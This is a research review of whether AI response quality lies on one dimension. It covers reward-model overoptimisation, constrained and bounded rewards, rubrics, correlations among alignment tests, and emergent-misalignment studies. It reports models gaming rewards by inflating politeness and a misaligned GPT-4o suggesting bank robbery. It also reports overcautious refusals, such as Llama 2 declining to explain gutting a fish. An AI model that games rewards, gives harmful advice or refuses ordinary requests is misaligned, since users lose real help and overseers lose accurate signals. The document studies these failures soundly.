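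He therefore separates ethics from arithmetic. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic because it had never learned the right procedure, not because it had picked a low level of skill from the many it knew. Asking it to grade an answer to 1111 + 2222 would draw on little knowledge that it hadn't already used to answer. Ethics is different because people's considered judgements of an action contain information that their choices at the time don't. For example, people say they wish they were more generous or didn't want cigarettes. A model that predicts such remarks has learned something about how people fall short of their own standards, and could use it to advise them to act better than they usually do.

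This makes extrapolation more promising for ethics than for addition, but Steiner identifies two limits. First, some bad ethical answers come from missing abilities, such as working out who a decision will hurt, and extrapolation won't supply these, just as it won't supply the ability to carry in addition. Second, people who want to improve don't want every ethical trait at its maximum. Someone who wants to be more generous usually has a rough idea of how generous, and doesn't want to give away their rent money. A vector that points from less generous to more generous doesn't encode where to stop.

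Current models are far better at arithmetic than GPT-3, so that example is dated. The reply to the objection is that many improvements are matters of degree, such as checking one's work more often or considering more of the people affected. A modest increase in these may help even if a very large one does harm. Steiner's argument doesn't predict how large an increase is useful, and he presented it as a reason to expect trouble rather than as an experimental result.

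### Whether a "goodness" direction is goodness

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the broadest version of the case on If Anyone Builds It, the website for their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They were answering a question about the original experiment on emergent misalignment, in which models trained to write insecure code also began professing Nazi views. If bad traits come as a bundle, good ones might too, and developers could perhaps improve them all at once.

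Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the result is a positive update, though a minor one, and say that relatively weak AI systems may turn out more useful than they had expected. Yudkowsky's first reaction was warmer. In a mailing list post, *Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says this is good news!*, Clark (2025) reports that Yudkowsky called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far and took it to suggest that good things were becoming tangled up in "a central preference vector".

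But Yudkowsky and Soares highly doubt that the direction inside the model is real goodness. It might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to finding out uncomfortable truths. They point to cases where models fail at trade-offs that people find obvious. In one, Llama 2 refused to explain how to gut a fish, on the grounds that this was not appropriate or ethical. Refusing to help with a poisoning and refusing to help gut a fish may lie in the same direction, with the fish refusal further along. They doubt that the result would be good if a superintelligence steered the world hard in such a direction.

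Their second argument is that a model can have a concept of goodness without acting on it. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a person in a psychotic episode, and then do it anyway. They think a light adjustment can make a model profess virtue or vice, and that what matters is the drives that determine which role it plays. They believe nobody knows how to make an AI robustly pursue one chosen concept among those it has.

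Developers could still use a good score to pick out good responses if this second argument were right, since best-of-n works regardless of the motives of the model that wrote them. The argument is more damaging to the idea that training can turn a concept into a lasting motive that would guide the model when nobody is scoring it.

The best reply to the first argument is that it concerns a superintelligence pushing as hard as it can, whereas a request for a 9 is a modest step past a 7. A modest step can improve quality even if going as far as possible in the same direction would not. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports both sides with a mathematical model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But in the same model, however little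 information is available, some proxy will improve on the starting point if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

A better-learned score might also track quality further up the scale. Gao and colleagues interpret their results as showing that larger reward models withstand optimisation better. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* goes further and argues that both regressional and extremal Goodhart are mistakes of over-optimisation that people should be able to avoid.

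Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate how far more preference data would extend the limit. If M is the number of comparisons that a reward model learned from, and K is the KL divergence from the original model, they find that the achievable gain in true quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

Increasing the optimisation pressure, K, helps until it reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, it risks overoptimisation. This limit rises very slowly with more data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

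The proof behind the formula assumes that comparisons give no information about responses that don't appear in them. That assumption rules out the generalisation that the hopeful view relies on. But Aouad and colleagues also tested the formula on pretrained models, which can generalise. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for true quality, and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The formula fitted the results closely, so the slow growth occurred in the smaller models too.

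Even if the limit is far away, developers need some way to know when they have reached it, and they can't tell from the score alone. In the length example, the score rises from 3.3 to 6.3, though someone who could judge the answers would notice them getting worse soon after 500 words.

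## The case that quality has several parts, some with a ceiling

On the third view, only some parts of a response's quality should be pushed further. An essay that scores a 7 may already have perfect spelling and be long enough, so an editor who wants a 9 would ask only for a better argument. A model that has learned goodness as a single direction will push spelling, length and argument together.

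### Ceilings, peaks and open ends

Some parts of quality, called saturating dimensions, have a ceiling. An essay with 20 spelling mistakes improves with each correction, but once all 20 are fixed, its spelling can't get any better. Following a required format and getting a checkable answer right have the same kind of limit.

Other parts have a peak, so quality rises and then falls as they increase. Length is one, as in the earlier example where the best answer had 500 words and one of 1,000 was worthless. Hedging is another. Medical advice with no caveats is reckless, and a warning about one dangerous drug combination improves it, but a reader may not find the advice among a dozen warnings. With politeness, there is probably a wide range where more makes little difference before it starts to grate. The best amount also depends on the occasion, because a letter of condolence needs more tact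 than a bug report.

Depth of insight and the usefulness of a plan have no known ceiling. A good plan might save a hospital a thousand hours a year, and a better one might save two thousand. The gains may get smaller, and there may even be a best possible plan, but nobody has come close enough to find out.

Ordinary training data can hide these differences. If every graded essay has at least five spelling mistakes, no more than 300 words and only modest insight, then quality rises with better spelling, greater length and more insight throughout the data. A reward model could fit a straight line to each and predict the quality of every training example correctly. For essays outside those ranges, only the line for insight might still be accurate.

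### How politeness can outscore accuracy

Suppose that the value of a response depends only on its accuracy, a, and its politeness, p. Politeness helps up to a level of 1 and adds nothing after that, but the learned score keeps counting it:

true value = a + min(p, 1)

learned score = a + p

Here min(p, 1) is the smaller of p and 1. If no training example has a politeness above 1, the two formulas agree on all the training data. They differ on a response such as Y below. Y might thank the user for a wonderful question and apologise in advance for any confusion, but get most of the facts wrong.

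| Response | Accuracy | Politeness | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Y | 0.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The score ranks Y first, although Y is the worst of the three. If quality peaked at a politeness of 1 and then fell as fast as it had risen, instead of levelling off, Y's quality would be −1.5, but its score would still be 4.5.

This is a mild case of extremal Goodhart. The score measures accuracy correctly everywhere, and its only error is that it keeps rising with politeness after more politeness stops helping. A few graded examples of grovelling would reveal this error.

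*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists "politeness inflation" among the ways models exploit a reward. It traces such failures to developers combining many features of a response into one number, so that very different responses can get the same score. For example, a response with 3.5 for accuracy and 1 for politeness may really be worth 4.5, but another response could get the same score without deserving it.

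Compression also limits how developers can repair the score. If they cap the whole score at 3, Y no longer beats X, but Z also gets a 3, so training doesn't reward the model for becoming more accurate. If they cap only politeness, at 1, the scores for X, Y and Z become 3, 1.5 and 4, their true values. Capping one part requires a separate score for each part, for example from a reward model with several outputs.

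### Thresholds on each part

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues put a threshold on each component of a reward. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One component measured how closely the model's line matched the wording of the real next line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for true quality, they averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and diversity.

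When the model was trained on either component alone, true quality rose and then fell. This turning point is called a proxy point. Because the components were correlated, the best pair of values for them together differed from their separate proxy points. A developer who finds each component's ceiling separately may therefore get both slightly wrong.

Their method then keeps the model as close as it can to the original while bringing each component to its proxy point. In simplified form, training maximises

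closeness to the original + μ₁(v₁ − θ₁) + μ₂(v₂ − θ₂)

where v is the model's average score on a component, θ is the threshold and μ is a weight. The weights change during training. When a component is below its threshold, its weight goes up, and when it is above, its weight goes down. In one version the weight can't fall below zero, so the model gains nothing by going past the threshold, which treats the component as if it had a ceiling. In another version the weight can become negative, so going past the threshold costs the model something, as it would with a peak.

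These two versions reached higher true quality than ordinary reinforcement learning with fixed weights, and the version with negative weights did slightly better at the end of training. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that it did better because, without negative weights, the intent score kept climbing past its proxy point. In a run three times as long, the version with negative weights was also more stable than ordinary training.

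This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one old model, one dataset and two components, with no human judges. The thresholds also apply to averages, so a model could meet a threshold for politeness by grovelling to half its users and being curt with the rest.

Later work has kept the basic design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies it to a single learned reward model, repeats the search for the turning point several times and uses the most cautious result. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledged that the standard theory guarantees good behaviour only for the average of the models produced during training, not for the final one. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) works on this problem. Its thresholds are minimums that the model must meet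 on some dimensions while it maximises another. This suits quality if some of its parts have a ceiling and others don't, since a developer could require adequate politeness and then push for insight.

### Scores that gradually stop paying

A threshold switches the reward off at one point. A gentler method bends the reward so that improvements count for less as a response gets better. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace the score r with

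u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Here r_ref is the score of a reference response that is already good enough, and σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that the Bradley-Terry model uses to turn a difference in scores into a probability. So u is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. The table gives u and, for comparison, the sigmoid without the logarithm.

| Score minus reference | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
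|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.02 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.12 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.88 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.98 |
| 6 | −0.002 | 0.998 |

With the log-sigmoid, raising a response's score from −4 to −2 adds 1.89 to the transformed score, while raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. A model therefore gains far more by improving its bad answers than its good ones.

Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time, and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and a KL penalty of strength 1, training multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about ten. With the log-sigmoid, the factor is only 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that learned scores are accurate enough to reliably distinguish two such responses, so the factor of ten would mostly amplify noise.

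The transform also changes what happens when developers add scores for different qualities. Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good enough on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second response's high harmlessness score makes up for its low helpfulness score. The transformed scores favour the first response. They are logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. If the verdicts on the two qualities are independent for a given response, the product is the chance that the response is good enough on both, which is 81% for the first and about 45% for the second.

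In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, models trained on transformed scores beat those trained on raw scores at every KL divergence tested, according to two AI judges. The transformed-score models also relied less on shortcuts such as telling people to consult a professional. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference near the 85th percentile of the original model's responses to each prompt. When they used a single reference for all prompts, the models did worse than those trained on raw scores.

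Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the plain sigmoid of the same gap as the reward, so it always lies between 0 and 1. They argue that a reward should have an upper limit and rise quickly at first, then level off. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model, with each of several methods for one pass through the training data. An AI judge then compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusting for length. The model trained on the raw score won 0.1% of these comparisons, while the one trained on the sigmoid reward won 70.8%.

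The log-sigmoid reached only 47.6% in this comparison, slightly worse than no reinforcement learning. That conflicts with the earlier result, though the two teams used different models and data, and Fu and colleagues used one weak KL penalty while Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths. A method that doesn't level off, and merely rescales the reward to run from the lowest to the highest value seen so far, reached 67.0%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from keeping the numbers small.

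Fu and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Many training algorithms use a second network, called a critic, to predict the rewards, and very large rewards make prediction harder. The sigmoid helped less with an algorithm that has no critic. They also report that the sigmoid did little to improve the best model found during training. It mainly kept models good for longer, which gave developers more time to stop training. This makes bounded rewards useful in practice, but it is only weak evidence that quality itself levels off.

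Applying the sigmoid or log-sigmoid to a single total score also has a limited effect, because neither ever changes the order of two responses to the same prompt. If Y scored higher than X before, it still does afterwards, so best-of-n would still pick Y. Reinforcement learning would push the model toward Y less strongly, but the ranking improves only if each part of quality has its own curve.

### Rubrics and the difference between great and excellent

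A rubric gives each part of quality a ceiling by construction. It is a list of yes-or-no criteria for a particular prompt, such as "identifies the condition as a medical emergency", and a second model checks which ones a response meets. The score is

r = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

A rubric for the earlier example might give accuracy a weight of 3 and politeness a weight of 1. If X and Z pass both criteria and Y passes only the one for politeness, X and Z score 1 and Y scores 0.25. Extra politeness cannot raise Y's score. But X and Z now tie, although Z is more accurate, so the rubric also puts a ceiling on accuracy, which is open-ended.

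*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ties matter more than any other mistake in a score. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β ideally multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β), up to a constant, where r is the response's score. If β is 0.1, the multiplier for a response that scores 1 is about 150 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. As the pressure grows, the trained model produces almost entirely the highest-scoring responses, so mistakes further down hardly matter. In the paper's mathematical model, a score that ranks only the best 10% of responses correctly soon gives nearly ideal results, while one that puts the best responses in the wrong order gives results that look fine at first and then collapse.

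Their remedy is to keep adding criteria that separate the best responses. They score a set of strong responses, take the two best and ask a language model what distinguishes them. They add that difference to the rubric as a new criterion, then repeat the process. In one medical case, two responses tied until the rubric gained a criterion about urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response mentioned.

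The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with these rubrics and compared it with a stronger version of the same model. On health questions, its win rate was 21.7% with the initial rubrics and 34.4% with rubrics refined over four rounds using varied, high-quality responses. On finance questions, it rose from 37.2% to 49.6%. The refined rubrics also allowed much longer training before quality fell. The same language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons, but scores on separate health and finance benchmarks improved too.

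The rubrics were still much weaker at comparing good responses. The initial rubrics agreed with the judge 66.2% of the time between two ordinary responses but only 40.3% between two good ones, with ties counted as mistakes. Four rounds of refinement with high-quality pairs raised agreement on good responses to 49.2%, which is progress on the part of the scale that matters when someone asks for a 9. However, the new criteria came from comparing responses that stronger models had already written, so the method of Zhang and colleagues can tell an 8 from a 7 if somebody supplies an 8, but it has no source of criteria for a 9 that nobody has written.

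### When a test tops out before the ability does

When a score stops rising, the quality may have reached its ceiling, or only the measure may have. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, reached its ceiling as a measure in 2026. In an earlier comparison of models, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro had solved six of the problems, or 13%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave the new model's score as 98%. Days later, Astra solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

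Each Tier 4 problem has an answer that is either right or wrong, so the test has a ceiling at 100%, but mathematical ability can go further. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To solve one, a model has to settle the conjecture with a proof that a computer program can check. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 for each. So a model can score close to 100% on one test and close to 0% on another test of much the same ability.

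Errors in a test can also set its ceiling too low. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones. Even a flawless mathematician might lose marks on a test with faulty problems, and a model would have to learn the errors to keep raising its score.

The difference matters for training as well as for testing. If a reward model gives full marks to every response, reinforcement learning can't favor the better ones, even if some are much deeper than others. Developers who see a flat score might conclude that the model can't get any better at the task. They can check this by looking for a harder test that separates the top scorers. There isn't one for spelling, because an essay with no mistakes has no mistakes on any test. Epoch AI could write one for mathematics using problems that nobody had solved, because a program can check a proof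 that no person has thought of. It is much less clear how to write a harder test for wise advice.

Politeness in the earlier example went wrong in the opposite way. The quality stopped at 1, and the measure carried on.

Even within technical work, a model that is further along overall can be behind on one part. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's overall capabilities index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

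### Who knows where the ceiling is

All these methods depend on someone knowing where the ceiling lies, which is the obvious objection to them. Moskovitz and colleagues found their thresholds by repeatedly checking true quality, and they acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to it. The results got worse when they moved the thresholds 10% up or down. If developers could check the true quality of any response, they would hardly need a learned score.

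The problem is probably less delicate than that result suggests, because 10% was a large error in this experiment. The intent scores in the researchers' plots run only from about 0.42 to 0.52, so a 10% shift covers roughly half that range. A rough estimate of the ceiling can be enough to correct a large mistake. In the politeness example, any cap below 2.5 puts X above Y, although the true ceiling is 1. But a cap that is far too low can put a worse response above X. With a cap of 0.2, a curt response with an accuracy of 2.2 and a politeness of 0.2 would beat X, though it is worth only 2.4.

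Smooth curves need more care because the result depends on where developers set the reference. Suppose they apply the log-sigmoid separately to accuracy and politeness, with a reference of 1 for accuracy. If the reference for politeness is 0, X has a 53% chance of being good enough on both, and Y has 37%. If the politeness reference is 2, the figures are 20% and 33%, so Y again comes out ahead. If it is at the true ceiling of 1, X and Y are almost level, at 37% and 36%, because the curve is still rising quite steeply there.

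Wang and colleagues take the reference from the model's own better responses, so they don't need to check true quality. This is a sensible point at which to stop trusting a learned score, but it has little to do with any limit on quality itself. It also discourages the kind of response someone wants when they request a 9, since going far beyond the model's current best earns almost no extra reward. Developers could raise the reference as the model improves, provided the reward model can still judge responses at the new level.

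For many parts of quality, though, the ceiling is known. A text can't have fewer than zero spelling mistakes, and people have seen many answers that are too long or too polite. Someone who holds the hopeful view could add that pretraining data includes countless complaints about grovelling letters, so models may be able to detect roughly where such excess begins without any new labels. It is fairly easy to set limits on the qualities that ordinary writers already overdo.

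It is harder to tell whether a part of quality has a ceiling when nobody has yet seen too much of it. More depth may seem better in every answer people have graded, but could still lose the reader at a level no answer has reached. Calling depth open-ended is therefore a prediction about responses outside the training range, and a developer who gets it wrong will fail to set a limit where one was needed.

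The sceptic's argument also still applies to the parts without a ceiling. The politeness example assumed that the score measured accuracy perfectly at every level. A real score for insight might reward confident generalisations or unusual vocabulary, and it would then become a worse measure of insight as the model raised its score. Splitting quality into parts lets developers stop increasing a part when more of it would be useless or harmful. Their ability to keep improving insight depends on whether a learned score for it stays accurate beyond the best examples it learned from.

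## Is there one dimension? Correlations and transfer between good traits

If goodness has one dimension, a model that is better than another on one good trait should usually be better on others too, and training that improves one trait should improve the rest. Researchers can check the first prediction by measuring several traits in many models and seeing whether the scores correlate. They can check the second by training a model on some traits and testing it on others.

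### What a principal component can show

Suppose 13 pupils sit 33 exams. A principal component is a recipe for turning each pupil's marks into one total, with a weight for each exam. The first principal component is the recipe that spreads the pupils out most. Its share of the variance is the fraction of all the differences in marks that this one total accounts for. If there are k exams, and every two of them have the same positive correlation ρ, then

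share = (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

For 33 exams, this gives:

| Correlation between every two exams | Share of the first component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 81% |

There is no agreed cutoff, but at 80% or more it would be reasonable to speak of one dimension, because a single total would predict most marks well. At 27%, a pupil's total would predict each exam mark only weakly.

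A small group inflates the first component's share of the variation. Thirteen pupils can differ in at most 12 independent ways, so even with meaningless marks the first component's share would be well above 3%. Researchers therefore compare the real share with the share they get after shuffling the marks.

One component can explain a large share of the differences between people even when good traits don't go together, because its weights can be negative. If candour and tact traded off perfectly, one component would explain all the differences between people on those two traits, but moving along it would increase one and reduce the other.

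### Thirteen models and 33 tests

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues ran this analysis on 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. Their 33 alignment tests covered deception, flattery, factual accuracy, health advice and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). They used Spearman correlation, which compares how two tests rank the models.

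The average correlation between tests was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled each test's scores among the models 10,000 times, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first component explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% for shuffled scores. So scores on the tests are somewhat related, but the first component leaves nearly three quarters of the variance unexplained.

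Poor tests may partly explain why these correlations are weak. Two tests of whether a model notices missing information agreed closely, but EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, which both measure reward hacking, did not. If two tests of the same fault disagree, at least one is probably noisy or narrow, which would also lower its correlation with tests of other traits.

Differences in ability could also inflate the common part, since more capable models might do better on everything. The researchers therefore estimated each model's ability from tests of science, mathematics and programming, and removed the part of each score that ability predicted. The average correlation fell to 0.063, though the first component still explained 28.8% of the variance. To predict the rankings on each test, the researchers used the first component of all the others. The predicted and actual rankings had an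 average correlation of 0.288, or 0.165 with ability removed.

Controlling for ability still leaves the effect of release date. If a developer works on honesty, flattery and medical advice for the same release, all three scores will rise together, even if improving one would not have improved the others. All 13 models came from one developer, which also measured them, and Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set of models. Finding out whether one trait affects the others requires changing it and measuring the rest.

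### Training on good traits

In the second part of their work, they chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction and oversight. A language model then wrote conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering, with criteria for a good response to each. In one conversation, a user can't find a study of turmeric for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited and asks whether it is real, and a good response withdraws the claim.

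The researchers ran an ordinary round of reinforcement learning but replaced 5% of the data with these conversations. They compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The trait-trained model scored higher on 44 of 53 tests that others had built for other purposes, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three, in the statistical sense.

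A narrower experiment is more informative about transfer. This time the 5% consisted only of health conversations, and the tests were unrelated to health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and got significantly worse on one. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for behaving honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Conversely, a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health tests.

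The conversations alone didn't produce these gains. Rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of ten representative tests, but when the researchers kept the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions instead, no scores improved significantly.

Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. Across the alignment tests, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. But seven of those 20 tests measure traits it was trained on. On the other 13, the average gain was only about 0.06, and the gains on two of them, for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, disappeared. This comparison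 may understate the improvement, because it leaves out cases where a model was right to refuse.

The trait-trained model also scored higher on tests of ability. It answered 76.2% of graduate-level science questions correctly, up from 71.5%, and solved 30.5% of software engineering tasks, up from 23.4%. Goodness and ability might share a dimension, or the baseline might have had an unlucky training run. The paper's error bars reflect variation among test samples, not among repeated training runs, so they can't show which explanation is right.

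The connection between good and bad traits also doesn't seem to be fixed. The researchers taught both the trait-trained model and an earlier model, which had not been through reinforcement learning, to give bad medical advice. Both got much worse on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, by 0.31 and 0.35. But on general questions about alignment, the earlier model's score fell by 0.46 and the trait-trained model's by only 0.07. Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that any long round of reinforcement learning might have produced this difference.

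This is the best evidence so far that improving some good traits improves others. It would be stronger if someone outside OpenAI repeated the work, since the company chose the traits, trained the models and built many of the tests.

### Many directions in one set of preferences

Even when two traits rise together across models, a person choosing between two responses may find that each is better on a different trait. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for separate dimensions in about 550,000 such choices. They ran each pair of responses through a reward model, which represents a response as a long list of numbers, and subtracted the rejected response's list from the preferred one's. They then found the principal components of these differences and used each component as a separate quality score.

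The table shows how often the scores picked the right response on a general test, RewardBench, and on four specific attributes. The "single score" is the output of an ordinary reward model trained on the same choices. The researchers used two reward models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Test | Single score (2B) | Best component (2B) | Single score (8B) | Best component (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
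| RewardBench overall | 73.3% | 73.5% | 86.2% | 86.9% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 71.9% | 89.9% |
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 89.3% | 95.2% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 83.8% | 91.2% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

On RewardBench, the first component performed best in both models and matched the trained score. So people's choices seem to have something like a main direction of quality. But the smaller model's single score did no better than chance at picking the more user-friendly response, while another component was right 80% of the time.

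These figures overstate how well the components perform, because for each attribute Luo and colleagues reported the best of 100 candidates (50 directions and their opposites), using only a little over 80 pairs of responses. If 100 people answered 80 such questions by tossing coins, the luckiest would get about 64% right. The results for humour and user-friendliness are well above that, so those components must have picked up something real. The larger model's advantage for scientific rigour is only about two pairs, which could easily be luck.

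In a second experiment, the researchers used five examples of each attribute to weight all 100 directions instead of picking a single one. Average accuracy on the attributes rose from 71.4% to 90.0% with the smaller model. With 100 random directions in place of the principal components, it still reached 84.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from fitting the score to a particular attribute, and less from finding the right components. With either set of directions, the best score for humour was different from the best score for overall quality.

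Some attributes needed similar weights. The weights for storytelling had a correlation of 0.87 with those for humour, but −0.35 with those for scientific rigour. A developer who pushes a model towards better storytelling might therefore also improve its humour and weaken its scientific rigour.

### Bad traits that arrive together

The best-known example of traits changing together is emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code.

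In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect with bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Training on good advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning could also cause it, even though the model then sees no bad examples to copy and gets only a number for each response. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

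They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Out of 2.1 million features, they found ten that strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest was active on text by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

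Even so, badness had more than one dimension. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend breaking the law more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas strengthening a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors. How models misbehaved also depended on the bad data they were trained on. Those trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

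In 2025, Soligo and colleagues identified a direction for misalignment in each model they studied by comparing its internal activity during bad and good responses. The directions from models trained on different data were very similar, mostly with a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, point out that the training sets behind this finding all consisted of people asking for advice. In the open model Olmo, they also found similar directions after training on bad medical and bad financial advice (a similarity of 0.77), but the directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activity lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while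 removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.3%.

They also found that rewriting bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average, although the content stayed the same. In all 12 combinations of model and training data they tested, the fine-tuned model gave its most harmful answers to questions that resembled its training data.

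Other work supports at least a partly shared mechanism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned responses from 27.7% to zero. The paper notes that blocking a shared route to misalignment would have this effect, but so would anything that made the model better behaved in general. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three misaligned versions of a small Qwen model. Three of the components that most affected misbehaviour were in the same places in all three versions, and activity from one version could partly replace another's.

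Across these results, bad traits seem to share some internal mechanisms, with the most overlap when the training data are similar. This does not show that badness is a single direction, and Li and colleagues' results count against that idea.

### Whether shared badness means shared goodness

Emergent misalignment could have a single cause that worsens many of a model's traits at once, while improving those traits beyond their original level would take separate work on each. Similarly, a drunk surgeon operates badly, writes illegible notes and insults the patient's family. Sobering up fixes all three, but it only makes the surgeon as good as before. To get better than that, the surgeon would have to work on operating technique, handwriting and manners separately.

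The repair results fit this comparison. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to cut the misaligned GPT-4o's rate of bad answers to 0.1%, and 120 examples of good health advice cut it to 0.5%. These rates can't fall below zero, so they can show that a model has recovered but not that it has become better than an ordinary assistant.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looked at the features that had become less active during training on bad advice. Strengthening one of them reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested. But many of the features that were best at restoring good behaviour did little to cause bad behaviour. If good and bad were two ends of one scale, weakening these features should have made an ordinary model bad.

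The most effective of these features also seems to have little to do with virtue. It responded to instructional text and to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a conversation. Strengthening it made answers clear, neutral and practical, while weakening it made them creative and whimsical. Strengthening the feature brings a model back to ChatGPT's default manner, and there is no reason to think that strengthening it further would make the model wiser.

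The direction for misalignment has a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Its misalignment direction had a similarity of 0.80 with the one from bad medical advice. Such tastes are odd but not immoral, so part of the direction may measure how far an answer is from what people expect an assistant to say. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's worry that a "goodness" direction gives too much weight to social consensus.

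Pretraining text may also contain a more uniform idea of villainy than of virtue. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that cause misalignment in four open models. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. A stock villain lies, cheats and hurts people, so a model that learns one of these habits can easily pick up the others. Stories also have stock saints and sages, and the hopeful view predicts that a model could pick up their traits in the same way.

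The health-only experiment is the most direct evidence that it can. Training a normal model on good behaviour in one field made it better than before in others, so the training did more than help a model recover. But many of the tests on which it improved count failures such as cheating and deception. A model with no such failures would get full marks even if it gave mediocre advice. On these tests, good traits may rise together because the model is losing a common set of faults. Exceptions include tests of medical and mental health advice that also give credit for what a good answer contains.

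### When people want different things

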